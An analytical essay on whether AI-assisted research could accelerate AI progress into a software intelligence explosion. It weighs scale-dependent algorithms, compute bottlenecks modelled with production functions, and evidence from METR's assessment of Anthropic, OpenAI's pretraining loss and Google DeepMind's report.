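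Better data partly makes up for this. The 1.9x yearly gain that Patel and Han measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP came mostly from data. It doesn't include the switch from LSTMs, because their oldest recipe was already a transformer. So a model of fixed size can keep improving for years after its basic design has settled. But the people who developed those recipes and datasets had more compute for experiments every year, so the result doesn't show what would happen if all compute stopped growing.

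The MIT figures may also understate how much past progress depended on scale. They include the mixture-of-experts design as a constant 2x gain, but the *Notes* cite two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The gain was 7x at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20x at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Reinforcement learning probably also works better on larger models, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce the success, though nobody has measured this properly.

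Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI. The post draws on a survey of well-documented models and tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Three methods that help at any size, including FlashAttention, together gave a 3.5x gain. The transformer gives a gain of 10x to 50x in large training runs. Josephson thinks that methods like the transformer, which need a lot of compute to produce their gains, may account for 99% of the total gain.

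One of Josephson's examples, multi-query attention, is weaker than it looks. The method saves memory by letting parallel attention calculations share their keys and values. It brought little benefit to the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* objected that anyone could have predicted this benefit from first principles. If so, researchers could have found the method without a large training run, even though its value depends on large models.

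### How much does this change r?

Estimates of r, the returns to software research, depend on the measured growth rate of efficiency. If growth in computing power inflates that rate, the estimates are too high, and AI-assisted research is less likely to accelerate on a fixed number of chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the error is small. AI companies probably compare each new model's methods with the ones they used a few months or a year earlier. Both sets of methods already use the transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out.

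Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3x. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company uses its 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model with its 2025 methods, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

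Even an error of this size could matter. If research effort tripled that year, r would be about 1.1 by the first calculation and 0.83 by the second, and the threshold for acceleration lies between them. If efficiency really improves 10x a year, a correction of the same proportion would lower r only from about 2.1 to 1.6, which is still above the threshold.

Davidson's reply is convincing for year-to-year comparisons, but it depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress. It also doesn't help with published estimates that cover a decade, where scale-dependent gains have had much longer to build up. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho says that earlier analyses of a software explosion ignored scale-dependent gains, which made an explosion look too likely, but that some also used figures for software progress that were too low, which had the opposite effect.

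Companies could settle much of this by publishing both of Davidson's calculations. They would need to train a small version of each new model with the previous year's compute and release the curve showing how the older methods improve with scale. They often train small versions before a large run, so the data may already exist.

### Would researchers find other kinds of gains?

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless compute also grows. In this model, capability is the smaller of T × A and T × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also rises.

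But they also offer a more hopeful explanation of the MIT results. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it well. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that help at a fixed size. We can't tell from the past decade how many such methods exist, because few people at the leading companies were looking for them.

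The *Notes* add that each level of compute may bring its own set of useful methods within reach. If so, progress after compute stopped growing would depend on how many of the methods at that level researchers had yet to find. Many or few could remain if growth stopped at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the past rate of progress would be a poor guide to what followed.

This matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP, but its drafters warn that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap could achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. At a factor of 1.9 a year, it would be about 25 times as much, so the cap would stay effective for much longer.

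### When ideas have to be tested

Finding a new method usually takes experiments, even if the method would help at any size. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. If millions of AI systems joined a company as researchers but its supply of chips stayed fixed, the company would have to divide those chips between running those systems and running their experiments.

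Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a common one:

Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- **Y** is the pace of progress.
- **K** is experiment compute.
- **L** is research labour, whether human or AI.
- **ρ** (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. The lower it is, the harder this becomes.

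The two coefficients of 0.5 give compute and labour equal shares. Suppose K, L and Y all equal 1 today, and only L grows. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and Y can never rise above 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2 that ceiling is 2⁵, or 32, so even unlimited labour would make research only 32 times faster. With ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 6.

As ρ approaches zero, the formula turns into the Cobb–Douglas function, which with equal shares is Y = √(K × L). Research speed then has no ceiling, even if K stays fixed: a hundred times more labour makes research ten times faster, and ten thousand times more makes it a hundred times faster.

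| Research labour | Pace if ρ = 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.8x | 2.4x |
| 1,000x | 32x | 10x | 4.9x |
| 1,000,000x | 1,000x | 24x | 5.6x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32x | 5.7x |

The three versions give similar results for a tenfold increase in labour but very different results for a million-fold increase. A company that has only recently begun to use AI researchers would therefore struggle to tell which version applies to it.

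A 32x speed-up would still fit a year of progress into about eleven days. But progress would slow down once the pace of research neared its ceiling, because more AI labour barely helps at that point, while each new doubling of efficiency needs more research than the one before.

Even without a ceiling, fixed compute makes acceleration harder. In the Cobb–Douglas case with equal shares, doubling research labour multiplies the pace by only 1.4. Like the losses Lambert describes, this raises the threshold for r from 1 to 2. Of the five fields in the previous section's table, only SAT solvers have a central estimate that high.

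Estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2x and 100x. One study of American manufacturing implies about −0.4. Forethought gives several reasons not to rely on these figures. They come from industries where labour per machine varied by only about 2x, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Studies over longer periods also tend to find values closer to zero, probably because firms learn to reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful.

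### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method is based on how companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy far more compute per employee. Economists summarise this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. A σ above 1 means that labour and compute replace each other easily and there is no ceiling. A σ below 1 corresponds to a negative ρ.

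Whitfill and Wu's main version gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of compute would not stop AI-assisted research from accelerating. Their other version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, gave −0.10. σ can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless without also adding large experiments.

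The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose a company used to spend a dollar on compute for every dollar of wages and now spends three. If it is buying raw compute, it has shifted its budget towards the input that became cheaper, as a firm does when one input can replace the other. If it is buying large experiments, each one now costs far more because the largest training runs have grown so quickly, and the company has kept buying them, as a firm does when it can't do without an input.

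The data can't show which description is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the 90% figure for OpenAI is right, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, not a third as much. Assuming the wrong ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over the years.

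The more optimistic result is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the main version gave a σ of 0.89. That is slightly below 1 and, if the shares are equal, implies a ceiling of a few hundred times today's pace. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive.

### Getting more out of the same chips

The simplest way around a shortage of compute is to run smaller experiments. If a test that uses a thousandth as much compute as a full training run is informative enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full run would take. The MIT experiments show that this can work. The transformer's steeper slope is clearly visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips of a type that Nvidia released in 2017.

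Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) is a more recent example. Magic, which builds AI for programming, has far fewer chips than the leading developers. It matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the training compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. This shows that a company with few chips can still make large gains, though Magic could also draw on research by companies with far more compute.

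Small experiments can also mislead. Kaplan's recipe for balancing model size and the amount of training text was wrong partly because it came from small models. Correcting it brings a slight gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a large one at 10²⁴, so anyone testing only at the smaller scale would have had little reason to change the recipe. A method that hurts at small scale but helps at large scale would be even harder to find.

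AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments by noticing flaws in an idea before testing it, stopping failing runs early and making fewer coding mistakes. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be 6x faster if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee. The survey is small, and none of the eight has seen such a situation. The gains from avoiding waste also end once a company has no wasted experiments left to cut.

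Most importantly, better algorithms may reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Doubling efficiency would then let a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Because both inputs in the production function would double, the pace of research would double whatever the value of ρ, and the bottleneck would disappear.

Sceptics reply that researchers need to experiment on models close to the current best. Suppose a company has 10²⁷ FLOP for experiments and its largest training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, so it can run ten full-sized tests. If efficiency doubles, the company will use the gain to make its best model better. A full-sized test will still take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company can still run only ten.

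Forethought answers that if the sceptics were right, algorithmic progress would already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of full-sized experiments that supply can support has fallen sharply over the past decade, yet progress hasn't slowed. Josephson thinks this overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown. A leading company's small tests may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which could be enough to reveal a scale-dependent method without a full-sized run.

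Both points are probably right, and together they suggest that medium-sized experiments matter most. That is moderately good news for progress on fixed hardware. If training runs stopped growing, the medium-sized tests needed to predict their results would stop growing too, and a company could keep running as many of them as it does now. But it couldn't increase their number as fast as its AI workforce grew.

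Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of compute would have little effect at first but could become serious after efficiency had improved by a few factors of ten. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute would rise at least 100,000x within a year without new hardware. The guess about ρ depends heavily on the view that a ceiling below 10x is implausible, which is based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

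Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experiments are the best way to make progress on this question. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much each team achieves. This would be very expensive with human researchers, and no company could give one team a thousand times more staff than another. A company could create a difference that large with AI agents, and the possible values of ρ would then give clearly different results.

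## What does AI-assisted research at the leading companies show so far?

Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and the outside evaluators who studied the increase think AI's help with research explains most of it. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026. Google DeepMind, however, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. The speed-ups at Anthropic and OpenAI may have causes other than AI doing research, and Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the public report.

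### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

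METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR measured the change with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results, which depend a good deal on the method:

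| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4x |

A 1.9x speedup would mean that Anthropic made almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. A 1.1x speedup would mean about thirteen months' worth, which is a very small gain. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's own figures may understate its earlier progress, in which case 1.4x is probably closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4x is too low.

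METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

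METR also looked for anything that might soon slow progress and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It saw no strong diminishing returns either (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If algorithmic gains were about to run out, the first signs should appear in Anthropic's internal data.

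Outsiders can't check this finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress were among the things it saw but could not describe.

### How solid is the factor of two?

The estimate depends partly on unreleased models in METR's data, which make it harder to argue that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that you can make that argument if you look only at released models.

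The points on METR's chart don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew the chart several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the points quite well. The difference matters because a jump happens once, whereas a steeper slope keeps adding to the gains.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, gives a reason to expect only a one-time jump. Mythos reportedly belongs to a new tier of larger models, so some of its lead may have come from extra training compute, and later models could return to a slower pace. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this explaining the whole year's progress. The same analysis suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.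 METR suggests the opposite, that Anthropic tunes its models less than others do, and there isn't enough public data to tell which is right.

Anthropic's own estimate was only slightly lower. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below 2x. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. In the private version, Anthropic also said the true factor could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97x.

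The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

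The result surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have increased the output of the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that research labour has risen about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

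1. **From overall progress to algorithmic gains.** Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms. Suppose it used to double four times a year, twice from each source. For it to double eight times a year while training compute still supplies only two doublings, algorithms have to supply six, or three times as many as before. If algorithms had supplied two thirds of the earlier progress instead of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses 2x to 3x, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

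2. **From algorithmic gains to labour.** Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the Cobb–Douglas production function with equal shares, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour if experiment compute stays on its old path. So algorithmic progress that is 2x to 3x faster needs 4x to 9x more labour.

3. **From the start of the speed-up to now.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the labour increase has to be about 10x.

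This means that each researcher does ten days of work in one. That is a stronger claim than saying each now has nine colleagues helping, because ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work as one.

Because the second step squares the number from the first, the answer depends heavily on which of METR's estimates you start from. This table applies the first two steps, assuming that algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and that AI caused the whole speed-up:

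| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithmic gains | Increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1.9x | 2.8x | 7.8x |
| 2.9x | 4.8x | 23x |

Direct evidence on labour varies just as widely. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models help them by about 12x, which fits Cotra's figure well. But they said 4x in the survey mentioned earlier, and technical workers in METR's survey said 1.4x to 2x. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic models, that increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

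Cotra argues that the speed-up could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A tenfold rise in labour isn't enough to establish that. The trend on METR's chart is now about 29 index points a year. If AI help increased labour tenfold over those 29 points, each point added about 8%. Cunningham and colleagues' rough threshold for a self-sustaining loop was 15% a point if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and 7% if it improves tenfold. The 8% estimate falls between these thresholds, assuming that a point on Anthropic's index is roughly equivalent to a point on Epoch AI's.

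Although Cotra expects very fast progress, the third step assumes that each algorithmic gain takes more work to find than the last. In this account, a roughly tenfold rise in labour makes algorithms improve only two to three times as fast.

### Was it AI or more chips?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is a separate input. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in experiment compute probably sped up. When researchers can write and launch ten experiments in the time one used to take, their company has a strong incentive to give them enough chips to run all ten.

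Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and research compute stays on its previous path, progress speeds up by about 1.7x. If the company also increases research compute to 2.5 times what it would have been, progress speeds up by 2.5x. Without the extra compute, AI would have to make researchers more than five times as productive to produce the same speedup.

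When labour and compute grow by the same factor, the formula assigns 55% of the credit to labour and 45% to compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with the other 20% unexplained. These numbers appear in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

One objection is that chips are scarce, so Anthropic may not have been able to increase research compute that much. According to Barlark, the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5x with every doubling for AI to deserve 80% of the combined credit. Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the adjustment that would be best if extra compute always cost the same. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company that constantly reconsiders how to use its chips.

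Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's share should be below 55%. This is evidence against another objection, that labour may matter more than the formula assumes.

Anthropic certainly had more compute to allocate. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But these totals include the chips used to serve customers, and fast growth was already part of the earlier trend. Tadepalli's argument holds only if research compute grew faster than before, and no public data show whether it did.

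Part of the disagreement may be about how to divide credit between AI and the extra chips. If the extra chips were useful only because AI agents had given researchers more ideas to test, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. That would explain what changed at Anthropic, but it would overstate how fast research would go on a fixed number of chips, because some of the speed-up would disappear without the extra ones.

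Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the assessment's twofold speed-up, without faster growth in training compute, counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra labour barely helps. This result doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. If Tadepalli is right, the result is weak evidence even against the extreme view, because the researchers also got extra compute. Davidson now thinks AI-assisted research is more likely to keep accelerating than he had thought, but that it "could still go either way".

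### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to its latest, all measured on the same held-out code. Cotra and Denain, writing with Cunningham for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out the most recent point, an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

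According to these trend lines, loss fell about 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before the break and about 0.12 in the nine months after it. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, its models' perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. The factor of seven is approximate, since METR gets anything from four to ten with other ways of fitting the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

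Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute and steady improvement in methods remove about the same proportion of the reducible loss each year, so the yearly fall should get smaller as less reducible loss remains. Even a fall of the same amount each year would therefore have been fairly good. OpenAI's yearly fall got much bigger, so the company must have increased training compute faster, improved its data or methods faster, or both. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

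Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, when Kaplan, its chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's proposal that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measures. Each company would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go on. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the reason is that OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

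### Why capability scores did not jump too

OpenAI's models' scores on other tests did not jump in early 2026, though a jump might have been expected if the models suddenly became much better at predicting text. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no break at that time, and neither does METR's own index, the MCI, which appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

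Techkoll describes an explanation that METR researchers proposed on December 5, in which a model's score depends on both how well the base model predicts text and how well the model uses a long answer to work through a problem. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve the second skill while barely changing pretraining loss. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, so their scores reflect both skills, while loss reflects only the first.

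Suppose an index rises 15 points a year (the numbers here are invented). In 2025, better use of long answers adds 12 points and better pretraining adds 3. In 2026, long answers add 5 points and pretraining adds 10. The index would keep rising in a straight line while the loss curve bent sharply downwards.

METR calls this a possible explanation, and the note has had less review than its full reports. If the explanation is right, the acceleration in loss is much weaker evidence that overall AI progress has sped up. It would also mean that one source of gains can slow without overall progress slowing, as long as another makes up for it. AI systems have more sources of improvement than a sorting algorithm does, so a plateau in one is weak evidence that the whole system has reached its limit.

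### A backlog at OpenAI

OpenAI's loss may have fallen so quickly because the company was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that most of the pattern fits what people in the industry already knew. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to where METR's fitted lines meet.

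The next large step seems to have come five or six months later, long enough for another big training run. So OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and used the extra chips it had built up, all without much help from AI. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim to know that it happened.

The numbers are compatible with OpenAI catching up after a slow period. From 2022 to November 2026, its fitted lines fall by about 0.19, or a little under 0.05 a year. That average is about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. If OpenAI would normally have improved at about 0.05 a year, it fell behind until early 2026 and then caught up. Anthropic's curve also fits this explanation. Its loss had kept falling, so it had less to catch up on, and its curve shows a weaker break.

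If OpenAI has been catching up, its loss should fall much more slowly once the backlog is gone, perhaps during 2027. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year without an unusual rise in training compute, catching up will no longer be a good explanation. Even a pure catch-up wouldn't show that pretraining was near its limit, because it would have required large gains that OpenAI had not yet put to use. But it would remove most of the reason to think that AI had made those gains come faster.

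### A late start at Anthropic

Anthropic's speed-up could be a delayed version of one that OpenAI had earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, points out that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. These models are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length.

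The 2024 speedup appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which had a similar speedup about a year later. Each company sped up once, by about 2x. If reasoning models had doubled the pace and coding agents had then doubled it again, progress should now be about four times as fast as the original trend, and it isn't. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 speedup, because they weren't good enough then, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later one needs a different explanation.

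METR's account is consistent with part of this, since METR says other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The dispute is about why Anthropic has kept up the faster pace since then. METR thinks the reason is mostly AI, but its evidence is redacted.

The shape of the trend is inconclusive. If AI's help keeps growing, you might expect progress to keep accelerating, but nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line on both sides of the break. By Cotra's third step, though, the growing help may be just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would also give a straight line.

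### Could the scores mislead?

A capability index has no natural unit. Halving a program's training compute is the same proportional reduction from any starting point, but it isn't clear that going from 140 to 150 on an index is as big an improvement as going from 110 to 120. The people who build the index choose a statistical model that sets the spacing between scores. A different but equally reasonable spacing could make a bend in the trend sharper or remove it.

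Several indexes can also show the same misleading acceleration, because they use similar tests, mostly with answers that a program can check, and companies train their models on tasks of that kind. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures and didn't find it in one of them, WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which may explain why progress on this benchmark did not accelerate.

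METR adds that models are nearing the maximum score on Anthropic's benchmarks. Scores near the maximum usually hide progress rather than exaggerate it. The measurement problems could therefore bias the estimate in either direction, which is one reason METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

### No clear speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. AI may still have helped maintain the pace, because that takes increasing research effort when each new gain is harder to find than the last.

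This is a useful check on Anthropic's result because it suggests that not all the leading companies have sped up. It also makes the special circumstances at the other two companies look more important. But the comparison is rough, since Google DeepMind reported on itself, while outside evaluators examined Anthropic's data.

### What a year of faster progress says about a ceiling

The evidence from Anthropic counts against a nearby ceiling, whatever caused the speed-up. A method can't improve past its ceiling, so every gain a company makes shows that the method was at least that far below it.

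Cunningham and colleagues found that a doubling of efficiency was worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that also holds for Anthropic's index, a gain of 29 points in a year is about 6.4 doublings of effective compute. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew 5x, in line with other leading models. That accounts for 2.3 doublings. By this rough estimate, the other 4.1 doublings are a gain of about 17x from better algorithms and data. Comparison sorting could not have improved that much even with AI help, because at 1,000 items it is already within 5% of the minimum possible number of comparisons.

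The 17x estimate could easily be off by a factor of several, because Anthropic's index may use a different scale and the calculation treats better reinforcement learning as better pretraining. But even a 3x gain would mean that, a year earlier, Anthropic's methods had at most a third of their best attainable efficiency.

It is much harder to say how much improvement is still possible. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the yearly growth rate is proportional to the share of the ceiling still unused. A method at 0.01% of its ceiling grows at 99.99% of its maximum rate, and one at 1% still grows at 99%. The slowdown becomes obvious only near the end, because the growth rate doesn't fall to half its maximum until the method reaches half its ceiling.

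Suppose efficiency starts at 0.01% of the ceiling and grows 10x a year. After two years it reaches 1%, and the growth rate has hardly changed. After two more years it reaches 50%, and a year later about 90%. Someone who saw only the first two years could not tell this curve from one with no ceiling.

Acceleration doesn't rule out a ceiling either. In the earlier example, growth more than doubled before it collapsed. If the 500x gap between AI training and the human brain is about right, gains of 17x a year would close it in a little over two years.

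This evidence is strongest against one of the three meanings of "level off", a slowing pace, at least at Anthropic. It is little help in judging whether each gain takes more labour and compute than the last. If Anthropic needed ten times as much research labour to double its pace, each gain now takes much more labour, and the faster pace will last only as long as AI's contribution keeps growing. If a one-time change in training explains most of the speed-up, the labour and compute needed for each gain may hardly have changed. Outsiders would need to know how much labour and experiment compute went into each gain to tell which explanation is right. METR saw some of the relevant figures, but Anthropic did not allow it to publish them.
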